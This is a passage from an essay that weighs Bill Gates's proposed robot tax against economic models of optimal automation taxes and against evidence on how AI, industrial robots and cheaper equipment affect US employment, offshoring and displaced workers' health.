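By their formula, if people's hours don't change, a 1% tax reduces output, net of the cost of the robots, by no more than about 0.01%. A 5% tax reduces it by up to 0.26%, and a 15.3% tax by up to 2%. Because the first percentage point reduces output so little, some tax is worthwhile whenever narrowing the wage gap helps the government redistribute. But the loss grows roughly with the square of the rate, which is a reason to keep the tax low.

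### Why the best rate falls over time

To find the best rate, Guerreiro and colleagues add several generations of workers to their model. Each person chooses a routine or non-routine occupation before starting work and cannot change it later, then works for four decades and is retired for two. They fit the model to US wages and occupations between 1987 and 2017, then calculate the best income tax and robot tax from 2018 onward.

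In the December 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% of a robot's price in the first decade, 2.2% in the second, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. By the paper's estimate, existing US taxes on business equipment already amounted to a 1.8% robot tax after the 2017 tax reform, so the best tax in the first decade is only 3.3 percentage points higher.

The robot tax rate falls because the workers who had already chosen routine jobs by 2018 gradually retire. Younger people can still choose, and the government doesn't want to make routine work too attractive to them. Under the best policy, 88% of people starting work in the first decade choose non-routine occupations, compared with 71% under existing taxes. If policy can't affect people's choice of occupation in the model, the robot tax is higher and falls to zero much more slowly.

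Faster progress doesn't strengthen the case for a lasting tax. If robot prices fall as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best tax starts slightly higher, at 5.7%, but drops to 0.2% in the second decade. The rate drops because routine workers' wages fall so far that it makes sense for them to work fewer hours, so a tax that raises their hourly pay does less good. If the government had started the tax in 1988, when more workers were in routine jobs, the best first-decade rate would have been 9.1%.

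Compared with the best income tax alone, adding the robot tax brings a small average gain, equivalent to a 0.21% increase in consumption. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, while non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much.

The government would find it difficult to keep to this plan. By the 2040s, a new group of older workers would have chosen routine jobs and be unable to switch, and the government would be tempted to tax robots again to help them. If young people expected that, fewer would train for non-routine work. Gates's idea of easing a transition fits the temporary tax, but the model supports such a tax only if the government can commit to ending it.

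The long-run rate of zero also depends on young people being able to choose a safer occupation. That assumption was reasonable for factory robots but is much weaker for the AI that Gates describes, which could replace paralegals and software engineers early. If AI competed mainly with well-paid workers, taxing it would raise their wages relative to everyone else's, so the same reasoning could support a subsidy.

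Guerreiro and colleagues also reject Gates's revenue argument, because automation in their model raises both output and total tax revenue. But payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare can shrink even while total revenue grows. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) notes that most research on the subject assumes governments raise enough money for essential services. These models are therefore more useful for judging whether a robot tax helps redistribute income than whether it could keep a trust fund solvent.

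### Estimates from US wages

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022), Costinot and Werning estimate the best robot tax without specifying how robots and workers share tasks. They imagine that the government discourages the use of a few robots and adjusts the income tax so that people at every income level are exactly as well off as before. If the government then has money left over, the robot tax was too low. This can happen because narrower wage gaps encourage people to work more and so pay more income tax.

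This method doesn't require judging how much inequality matters, because nobody's position changes. The best tax depends on how an additional robot affects wage gaps, how heavily the government taxes extra earnings, how people's hours respond, and how large total pay is compared with spending on robots.

Costinot and Werning use estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how industrial robots affected high and low wages in different parts of the US between 1990 and 2007. Their main result is a robot tax of 4.28%, within a range of roughly 3.8% to 6.4%. The top of the range assumes that people work less as they become richer, enough that a rise in hourly pay leaves their hours unchanged.

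The published figures vary. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an article from MIT's news office, gives a range of 1% to 3.7%. That range probably comes from an earlier draft, since *When robots proliferate should protectionism prevail*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reported the same numbers in 2019. Either way, the tax is small. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

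The estimate is hard to extend to AI. It is based on factory robots, and total US pay was 245 times what the country spent on them. The method also counts only changes in relative wages. If an additional robot lowered every wage by the same percentage, the best tax would be zero, however much workers lost. The argument therefore doesn't support taxing AI out of concern that it will push down pay in general.

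Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax on machines can fall as machines improve, even while inequality rises. In their example, better machines become a larger part of the economy, and each additional one has less effect on the wage gap. The government responds to the higher inequality by raising income tax instead.

Their results change a lot if the government can't adjust the income tax. In a simulation where it can adjust both taxes, the robot tax never exceeds 5.43%, even if the government cares only about the poorest people. But if the income tax is stuck at 27%, the same government would tax machines at about 126%. A government that cared nothing about inequality would subsidize them by 11%, to undo some of the redistribution. Political deadlock could therefore justify a much higher robot tax, or even a subsidy, but the benefits of either would be tiny compared with those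 of correcting the income tax.

Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, is more skeptical, finding that the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them as they become cheaper. In the paper's 2018 version, the optimal US tax was positive but became negligible as robot prices fell.

The possibility of a subsidy may come from Thuemmel's more detailed model of work, which separates non-routine manual jobs from non-routine office jobs. If robots replace bookkeepers but make cleaners more productive, a robot tax would help bookkeepers at the expense of cleaners, who often earn less. Thuemmel finds that a better income tax would achieve most of the possible gains, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment would add almost nothing. The Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?* presents his research as a reply to Gates and reports that he doesn't recommend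 the tax.

### When displaced workers can't borrow

Those three models justify a robot tax as a way to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that companies automate too much even if the government doesn't want to redistribute. In their model, displaced workers take time to move into new work and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime.

Suppose a worker earning $50,000 a year loses her job, earns $20,000 a year for two years while she retrains, and then gets back to $50,000. She could spread the $60,000 loss over many years if she could borrow enough against her future pay. Otherwise, she has to cut her spending sharply, and an extra $1,000 during those two years is worth far more to her than $1,000 later. The company compares profits now with profits later at the market interest rate and doesn't account for her greater need for money now,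 so it may automate immediately even when waiting would help its workers more than it would cost the company.

Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper estimates a 4% welfare gain from slowing automation. The gains remain substantial even if the government provides generous social insurance. The 4% figure is much larger than Guerreiro and colleagues' 0.21%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Guerreiro and colleagues measure what a robot tax adds to the best possible income tax, whereas the government in Beraja and Zorzi's model lacks the tools to help all the workers who can't borrow.

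This is probably the best theoretical support for Gates's 2017 remark that governments should be willing to slow adoption somewhat. Speed could also matter for retraining, because if a million people need new skills within three years instead of fifteen, courses may fill up and many will wait longer without a wage. But the argument supports slowing adoption only while workers adjust. It doesn't support a permanent payroll tax on every machine, least of all on one that does work that people stopped doing decades ago.

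A displaced worker who can't borrow also needs cash during the two bad years. Because FICA revenue goes to Social Security and Medicare, she may get nothing from it until she retires, unless the tax lets her keep her job longer or Congress spends the money differently.

### If AI replaces most labor

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers a more extreme future in which machines can do almost all paid work. According to an accompanying disclosure, Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input into the analysis.

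Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, workers receive a shrinking share of income, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on labor then no longer raise enough revenue. Their formula for the most these taxes could raise depends on labor's share of income and on how much less people work when taxes rise. If that response has an elasticity of 0.5, as Costinot and Werning assume, the maximum is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income. At a 30% share it falls to 26%, about what all US taxes raise now, and raising that much would require taxing labor at 87%. At a 10% share the maximum is less than 10% of output.

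Korinek and Lockwood would replace labor taxes mainly with taxes on consumption. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on everyone's wages and on the wealth they already own. The tax also falls on people who live off investments, but it doesn't make building another machine less profitable, because the rate is the same whenever people spend. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all existing US taxes.

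Korinek and Lockwood would accept taxes on AI tokens or robot services in this first stage only when the buyer is a consumer. A family would pay tax on an AI tutor, while a law firm would pay none on the AI system that replaced its paralegals. Gates wants almost the reverse, since he is mainly concerned with employers. Korinek and Lockwood would generally leave robots and computing hardware untaxed at this stage, because they follow Diamond and Mirrlees in objecting to taxes on inputs.

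Their result on wages follows almost entirely from how they model workers. They treat a more productive worker as equivalent to several less productive ones, so workers are perfect substitutes and a robot tax can't narrow the wage gap between them. They also say that they leave out taxes intended to steer technology toward helping workers. Their argument is therefore strong on how to raise revenue but doesn't refute Guerreiro and colleagues.

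Korinek and Lockwood allow two exceptions. If evasion or administrative costs keep consumption taxes too low, some tax on investment returns becomes worthwhile, since the first small increase reduces inequality with almost no loss of efficiency. The government can also tax rents, which are returns beyond what an investor needs to go ahead. If an AI company would have built its system for a 10% return but earns 40% because it has no competitors, taxing part of the difference wouldn't have stopped it. Such profits are hard to tell apart from a reward for taking risks. If the government can't separate rents from ordinary returns, they find that it should tax both more heavily than it would tax ordinary returns alone.

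In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use more and more of the economy's output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would miss that output, so the government would have to tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less to grow for later. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. It rises to about 11% if people are less willing to wait for consumption and AI capital grows quickly.

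The 4% tax on AI systems is much heavier than the robot taxes in the other models, though the rates look similar. On $1 million of robots, Guerreiro and colleagues' 5.1% tax costs $51,000 when they are bought, while the tax on AI systems would take about $40,000 every year from the same amount of capital. The AI tax also addresses a much more remote problem than the one Gates raised with Klein.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible scale of these changes to the introduction of the modern income tax in the early 20th century. But Korinek and Lockwood think existing tax systems could adapt. Many countries already have large consumption taxes, and corporate income tax could become the basis for taxing AI systems because it already applies to legal entities that aren't people.

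### How these rates compare with FICA

The 15.3% FICA rate applies to wages, while the robot taxes in these models apply to the price of a machine, so comparing them requires expressing both as shares of the machine's cost. A 5.1% tax on a robot's price raises its yearly cost by about 5.1%, ignoring power and repairs. The table compares that with $7,650, the full FICA charge on a $50,000 job.

| Yearly cost of the machine | $7,650 as a share of that cost | A 5.1% robot tax |
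|---|---|---|
| $46,175 | 16.6% | $2,355 |
| $40,000 | 19.1% | $2,040 |
| $20,000 | 38.3% | $1,020 |
| $10,000 | 76.5% | $510 |

The first row matters most for efficiency because the full charge starts to change an employer's decision when a machine costs $46,175. At that cost, FICA as a share of the machine's cost is more than three times the highest rate in Guerreiro and colleagues' main plan. The charge on a $10,000 machine is very large relative to its cost and could raise prices, but the employer still automates.

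As machines become cheaper, a FICA charge rises relative to their cost, while the optimal tax falls in most of these models. Gates wants the government to keep collecting what it used to collect from the worker, so his charge depends on the wage. In the models, the tax depends on how much one more robot widens the wage gap, and that effect may shrink as robots get cheaper.

Charging only the employer share, $3,825, would be closer to the tax rates in the models. The charge would start to change decisions when the machine cost $50,000. At that price the rate would be 7.65%, slightly above the top of Costinot and Werning's range. Acemoglu and colleagues' automation tax of 10% to 13% comes closest to full FICA, largely because they assume that employment is already too low.

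Costinot and Werning's formula for a government that can't change its income tax can also produce a 15.3% tax on machines. With the numbers from their simulation, that rate would suit a government that wanted an income tax rate of about 39% but was stuck at 27%. Someone who thinks the US is in that position could defend a charge close to full FICA, although raising the income tax would still work much better.

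### Which assumption does Gates dispute?

In the essay that Going Concern reprints, Gates answers the efficiency objection partly by arguing that innovation will make society rich enough to tolerate some waste. He could fairly call the waste small. Guerreiro and colleagues' formula implies that a 15.3% tax on robots would lower output by up to 2%, or about two years of the additional growth in Dynan and colleagues' most severe AI scenario.

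But a society rich enough to afford a robot tax could also afford to give displaced workers more money directly, and Diamond and Mirrlees's result implies that this would leave more to share. To answer this objection, Gates would have to show that the government can't reach those workers through other taxes and payments, or that they lose more than money.

He makes the second of these claims in his other argument, about the wider value of work, which conflicts with how the models treat a job. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, people dislike work and do it only for the income, so a displaced worker who received the same income without working would be better off.

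Korinek and Lockwood, citing research by Korinek and Juelfs, describe when that assumption would fail. Paying people only if they work makes sense if their work benefits others, for example through stronger social ties or political stability, or if people underestimate how much they gain from it, such as structure in their daily lives. In either case, a job loss does harm that both the employer and the worker overlook. A tax on machines could then be justified even if the government had every other tax that Diamond and Mirrlees assumed, but the right rate would depend on the size of that harm, and there is no reason to expect that rate to be 15.3%.

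## Would the tax protect jobs?

A FICA-sized charge on machines would probably delay some job losses by months or a few years, but prevent few of them. AI has not yet noticeably reduced total US employment, though employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for jobs it can do. The charge could also reduce factory employment, because American manufacturers employed more workers when tax breaks made their equipment cheaper.

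### Fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed US figures come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could take over and split them into five groups. They measured how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

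Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations by about 4%, so the authors see no widespread job losses. More recent growth looks weaker. Richardson, of ADP Research, reports that in the year to June 2026, employment fell by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations and grew by 0.6% in the least exposed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That puts employment in the two most exposed groups 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% below in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

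A gap this large barely changes total employment because it involves so few workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of all jobs at these firms.

The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations are no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs, but employers are hiring fewer of them. Abbott and Bogenschneider's charge for layoffs would therefore miss nearly all of this gap. A charge on lost payroll would apply if the company's total pay fell.

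Little evidence suggests that workers are keeping these jobs by accepting lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the number of jobs in exposed occupations has changed, while base pay in those occupations has not fallen behind.

To see whether AI was replacing these workers or helping them, the authors used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. A tax on all AI use would therefore also fall on uses that seem to go along with more hiring.

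Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but the authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrinks to about 9 points, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero with much confidence. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be especially good at what people learn in college. Employment in the two groups of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

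But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains even without technology firms and computer occupations in the sample. AI probably explains part of the gap, but 19% likely overstates the effect.

Broader studies find little change so far. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that in June the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, concluded the same month that large-scale displacement remained limited.

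### Why "AI layoffs" are a poor measure

News reports often rely on layoffs that employers blame on AI, which the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts each month. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced US job cuts in November 2026 at 75,321. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site that relays the firm's figures. From January to November, cuts attributed to AI totaled 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, up 160% from a year earlier. The tracking site Jobloss.ai counts far fewer, with 130,000 since January 2025.

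These are announced plans, some of which will take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may rather hear about AI than about weak sales. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, which reflects the timing of a few large companies' announcements more than what AI could do. Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast say a company's plan should name the work AI will change, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

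AI doesn't appear to be causing mass layoffs in the wider job market. Total announced job cuts were down 41% in the first 11 months of 2026, and unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But layoff counts leave out the young people whom employers never hired, so a low count doesn't prove that AI is harmless.

### Call centers

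*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts the number of call center workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the 70 quarters in Revelio's data, which go back to 2009. All eight were in the past two years, and the latest fall was the steepest.

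The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio Labs also compares call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in both grew together before ChatGPT. Since then, call center employment has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

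Among workers in these countries who leave call centers for other jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Some workers' losses are therefore larger than the 5.3% fall suggests.

The Philippines has so far avoided the decline. Its contact centers and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. Rogelberg (2026) also found, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, that overseas call center employment was still growing in May. The decline and this growth could both be occurring if companies are closing call centers in expensive countries faster than they are opening them in cheap ones. AI may still have replaced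 some workers in the Philippines, because employment there might have grown faster without it.

### What industrial robots did to employment

The best-known evidence that robots reduce employment is Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's research, which Costinot and Werning used. In parts of the US whose industries adopted more robots, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *IFR refutes MIT professor’s research about robots’ impact to jobs* (2020) describes the losses as falling on blue-collar communities.

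Studies of individual companies often find the opposite. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) cites research from France and Spain in which companies that adopted robots went on to employ more people. One of the French studies is by Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves, with Claire Lelarge.

Competition can explain how companies that buy robots add workers while total employment falls. Suppose a town has two factories with 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 75. A study of companies that bought robots would find a 10% increase in employment, but the town has lost 15 jobs. The town's total matters more for judging whether a tax would protect workers.

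National employment can remain stable despite losses in some towns if cheaper goods leave people with more to spend elsewhere. The International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026) relies heavily on a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who examined 17 industrialized countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing working hours. The effect of industrial robots on total employment is still in dispute, but there is good evidence that they harmed some places.

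### The argument that automation creates jobs

The economist James Bessen replied to Gates within days of the 2017 interview. *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs* (Bessen and Cianciolo, 2017) argues that automation's effect on jobs depends on demand. If a machine halves the labor needed for each sale, employment falls unless sales at least double. A lower price can increase sales that much when a product is expensive and people want much more of it.

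Bank tellers are their best example. Cash machines reduced the average number of tellers in an urban branch from 20 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more. The number of branches rose by more than the roughly 54% needed to keep all the tellers in work. Teller employment grew by 2% a year after 2000. Paralegal employment also grew between 2000 and 2013, even though software had taken over much of the document searching.

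Their example from the textile industry is less reassuring. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers rose. People bought ten times as much cloth each, but at 2% of the labor per yard, that took only a fifth as much labor per person. The industry added workers largely because the US population grew about thirteenfold. Once people had enough cloth, automation cut the number of cotton textile workers from 400,000 to 16,000.

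Gates's reply depends on his forecast, quoted in Manufacturing Dive, that AI will spread through the whole economy "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations". A more basic problem with applying the bank teller example to AI is that cash machines did only part of a teller's job, so every new branch still needed tellers. If AI could do the whole job, opening new branches would not create teller jobs.

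At present, AI often does only part of the job. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues stayed the same, a company with 100 workers would need only 87, but if issues grew by 15%, it would need all 100. Bessen's argument works well for this kind of tool, but it gets weaker as AI needs less human help, which is also when a tax would matter most.

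Bessen agrees with Gates that some workers will lose out and that the government should pay for retraining. He objects to taxing robots to pay for it because he thinks that would slow the creation of the jobs those workers need.

### The robot industry's objection

In its 2017 reply to Gates, the International Federation of Robotics pointed out that US carmakers and their suppliers had installed more than 60,000 robots between 2010 and 2015 while adding 230,000 employees. But the industry would probably have been hiring with or without robots, because 2010 came just after a recession that had bankrupted two of the three big American carmakers.

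The federation's newer evidence is better, though less favorable to factory workers than its headlines suggest. The Impact of Robots cites a study in which plants hired 24% more people in the year they adopted robots. That figure doesn't measure total employment, because some existing workers may have left, and the increase was concentrated among engineers, technicians and managers. The paper also acknowledges that robots reduce demand for low-skilled workers in industries such as car manufacturing and logistics, and push down wages there.

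When Acemoglu's research on the US appeared in 2020, the federation objected that his data stopped in 2007, according to The Robot Report. That is a fair reason not to apply his numbers to today's robots, but the study the federation favors, by Graetz and Michaels, also uses data that stop in 2007.

The International Federation of Robotics represents companies that would sell fewer robots if governments taxed robots. Its president is an executive at Teradyne Robotics, and its vice president runs the robotics division of Stäubli, a Swiss manufacturer. In 2026 the federation signed a joint declaration asking governments for tax policies that encourage investment. These interests are a reason to check its choice of evidence, but they don't undermine its argument that governments should tax profits rather than the tools that produce them. Diamond and Mirrlees, who had no commercial interest in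 the question, reached a similar conclusion.

### What happened when machines became cheaper

Even if machines remove jobs, taxing them might not save any. No country has charged payroll tax on robots, and South Korea's so-called robot tax was a cut in a tax credit. The best evidence therefore comes from the opposite policy. The US government made machines cheaper by letting companies deduct their cost from taxable income sooner.

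Curtis and colleagues used confidential census records to study American factories from 1997 to 2011. The extra first-year deduction, available from 2001, helped some industries more than others because the ordinary rules made some wait longer for their deductions. Paper mills, for example, spread the cost of equipment over seven years, while timber cutters spread theirs over five, even for similar machines. The researchers compared the third of factories that gained most with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2001.

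Factories that gained most increased their yearly investment by 15.8% relative to the others, and by 2011 their relative employment was 9.5% higher. The number of production workers, who are most likely to compete with machines, rose by 11.5%, and the number of other staff rose by 8.1%.

The authors attribute about 90% of the increase in production workers to growth in output. Cheaper equipment lowered the factories' costs, so they made and sold more and needed more of every input, including workers. Machines and production workers were also complements, meaning that a factory with more machines needed more people to run them.

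Employment at the factories rose, but average earnings fell by 2.7%. The authors attribute the fall to a larger share of young and less educated workers. They find similar effects in data covering whole industries, so the extra jobs didn't simply come from competing factories.

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, studied the same tax break by comparing counties. The tax break raised local employment at a cost of $53,000 per job, again with no increase in average earnings. That is much less than the $163,000 per job that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for capital tax cuts, and close to the $46,000 they calculated for labor tax cuts. But employment rose once and then leveled off, while the stock of machines kept growing. Over time, companies seemed to become more willing to use machines in place of people.

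If cheaper equipment led factories to hire more workers, more expensive equipment would probably lead them to hire fewer. A broad tax on machines could therefore destroy some of the jobs Gates wants to protect. This is a serious objection to a charge per robot, which a growing factory would owe on every robot it bought. A charge on lost payroll would largely avoid the problem. If a factory with 100 workers bought robots and grew to 110 workers, its payroll would rise and it would owe nothing.

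### Why AI may be different

The write-off studies are strong evidence about ordinary factory equipment but much weaker evidence about AI. Robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide in the years Curtis and colleagues studied. The tax break mainly paid for equipment such as presses and cutting machines, which need operators. An AI system that answers calls by itself can take more calls without an operator.

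The authors found larger employment gains in industries more likely to adopt robots. They also cite a Finnish study in which subsidies for advanced technology increased employment. Both findings suggest the result isn't limited to old-fashioned machinery, but neither concerns software that can do most of an office job.

Faster write-offs also reduced the cost of investment by only about 2.5% on average, though the authors think they were worth considerably more to companies short of money because they provided cash early. Replacing a worker with AI can reduce the cost of a task by far more than that. A company that might respond to a small saving by expanding its existing way of working may respond to a large one by no longer employing people for the task at all.

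Going by the ADP figures, a tax would protect jobs best if it fell only on AI that takes over workers' tasks. But a company can use the same AI model to replace some workers and help others.

### A delay for most jobs

Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a customer support company, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. He has a commercial interest in such forecasts, but his figures are useful for testing an equal charge. The table applies them to a worker paid $50,000, who costs the employer $53,825 a year.

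| | AI saves 25% | AI saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the AI | $40,369 | $26,913 |
| Cost with a $7,650 charge | $48,019 | $34,563 |
| What the employer still saves | $5,806 | $19,262 |

The employer would replace the worker in both cases. For this job, an equal charge would change the decision only if the machine cost between $46,175 and $53,825 a year.

Machines tend to get cheaper, so the cost of many will fall through that range. If the cost of doing this job by machine fell by 5% a year, it would take about three years to drop from $53,825 to $46,175, and the charge would keep the worker employed for that long. If the cost fell by 20% a year, the charge would keep the worker employed for only about eight months.

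A delay can still be worth having. Eight more months at $50,000 a year is about $33,000 in pay, and a worker who knows what is coming can use the time to save or retrain. A delay would also spread out the job losses, which helps if many people would otherwise need new jobs at once. This fits Gates's modest claim that a tax would slow the change a little. A delay offers much less to a 45-year-old who hoped to stay in the same occupation until retirement.

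A higher charge would save more jobs. It would have to exceed $13,456 a year to save the worker's job in the 25% example, and $26,912 in the 50% example. Those amounts are 27% and 54% of the wage, well above the 15.3% FICA rate. Charges that high would also give companies a stronger reason to move the work elsewhere.

### Work that could move abroad

Companies can replace an American worker with a foreign worker instead of a machine. Take the customer support worker whose job AI could do for $26,913, and assume that a call center abroad would charge $30,000. Without a tax, the company chooses the AI. With a $7,650 tax, the AI costs $34,563, so the company sends the work abroad. The job then goes to a foreign worker, the American worker is still unemployed, and the US government collects nothing from the tax.

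A charge on lost payroll would apply whether a company automated jobs or moved them abroad, because its US payroll would fall by the same amount. Taxing offshoring might help the proposal in Congress, where a bipartisan group has introduced a Keep Call Centers in America bill. The Straits Times warns that such bills may already be discouraging companies from expanding in the Philippines.

A company could avoid the tax by moving its factory and robots abroad. If a US factory owed $76,500 a year on robots that had replaced ten workers, and moving to Mexico added only $50,000 a year to its costs, the owner would have a reason to leave. If the factory left, any technicians who looked after the robots would lose their jobs too. Congress could put a matching charge on imports, but customs officials would need to know how much of the work machines had done in each foreign factory.

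The International Federation of Robotics argues that automation brings production home because companies with robots depend less on cheap labor. That is plausible for goods that are expensive to ship, and a US robot tax would weaken the incentive to bring production back. Other countries would probably keep automating. The federation reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the US installed 38,000 in 2025.

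The risk that companies would move work abroad varies widely by industry. A hotel has to clean its rooms on site, and a builder has to put up a house where the buyer wants to live, so companies in hospitality and construction would mostly have to pay the tax or keep their workers. Customer service and software engineering are far easier to move, and they are among the jobs Gates expects AI to take first.

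## Should society hold back automation that would be cheaper?

Society should sometimes hold back cheaper automation, because a company that automates a job counts only its own costs, and part of the harm from the job loss falls on other people. This is a good reason to slow automation while workers find new jobs, and perhaps to keep a few roles for people permanently. Protecting ordinary jobs indefinitely is harder to justify, because it costs more and more as machines get cheaper.

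### When the cheaper machine costs society more

Suppose a machine that costs $45,000 a year could replace a clerk on a $50,000 salary, who costs the employer $53,825. The company would save $8,825 a year, or $6,972 after corporate tax. If the clerk then spends a year out of work, the government loses $7,650 in FICA taxes and about $5,000 in income tax, and gets back only $1,853 in corporate tax. The clerk loses $41,175 in take-home pay. The company is better off, but overall the three have lost $45,000, the price of a machine to do work that somebody was available to do. (This counts the clerk's free time as worth nothing.)

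If the clerk immediately finds an equally productive job, society gains $8,825 a year instead. If she finds one after a year, the savings take about five more years to make up for the loss. If her new job pays 20% less because she is less productive in it, the savings never make up for the loss. Gates's remark to Klein that society need not choose the cheaper AI is therefore right in some cases, depending mostly on what happens to the worker afterward.

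Job losses also hurt families and towns. In the August essay, Gates cites research suggesting that factory closures in parts of the US contributed to more opioid overdose deaths. Local shops also lose customers when a factory closes, and the factory's owner doesn't pay for any of this.

*The AI Layoff Trap* applies similar reasoning to companies' sales, since displaced workers are also customers. Suppose the clerk spends $20,000 less a year, 1% of which would have gone to her old employer. The employer loses $200 in sales, while other companies lose $19,800. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the cost each company imposes on others. In the paper's model, the loss grows with the square of the gap between the company's costs and society's, so a tax that closed only half the gap would still remove three-quarters of the loss.

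The argument about lost sales is weaker than the argument about harm to the workers themselves. If the company cuts its prices or pays out higher profits, its customers and shareholders may spend much of what the clerk no longer can. The government could also use the tax revenue to replace some of the clerk's income, which would reduce the loss of sales.

### How job loss affects health and happiness

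Losing a job seems to harm people's health and happiness, and lost income may not be the only reason. The pandemic offers a partial test, because the US government gave displaced workers unusually generous support. *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* uses data on more than 15,000 US workers in shops, restaurants and hotels, some still employed and some recently displaced, and follows more than 3,000 of them over time. Job loss made people less happy and more distressed, worsened their sleep and lowered their ratings of their own health. Money worries probably explain part of this, since the support didn't replace everyone's pay in full.

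*Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) counted the layoffs of 7,234 Americans between 1979 and 2012, then looked at deaths over the following ten years. Compared with people who had never been laid off, those with one layoff had 18.7 extra deaths a year per 10,000 people, or almost two per 100 over ten years. Those with two or more layoffs had 32.6 extra deaths a year per 10,000. But the estimate for one layoff is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 36.2, and companies may be more likely to lay off people already in poor health.

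Mass layoffs at Chinese state-owned companies partly avoid that problem, because they resulted from a change in government policy. Song and Lim (2020), in *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality*, studied 3,494 workers using surveys from 1991 to 2015. At any given time, workers who had lost their jobs were 50% more likely to die than those who had not. For people who lost their jobs in their thirties, the risk was about two and a half times as high. But managers may still have kept the healthiest workers. The companies also often provided housing and medical care, so workers could lose much more than a wage.

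Some of the cost falls on public services. *Health and mass unemployment events*, a review of research on large layoffs and closures, cites a British study of workers who had lost their jobs. The long-term unemployed saw their family doctors 57% more often than those who had found new work, and went to hospital twice as often. Poor health may have kept some of them from finding work, so unemployment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The review also reports 24% higher odds of less than good health 10 to 20 years after coal mine closures.

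An employer might take some of this harm into account if workers could offer to work for less. The clerk in the example could match the $45,000 machine by accepting a salary of about $41,800, and she might do so if she expected unemployment to make her ill. But judging by the ADP pay data, few workers seem to be making that bargain. The health studies also concern people who lost jobs, and a 23-year-old who never gets hired may suffer more or less than they did.

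### The case for using the machine

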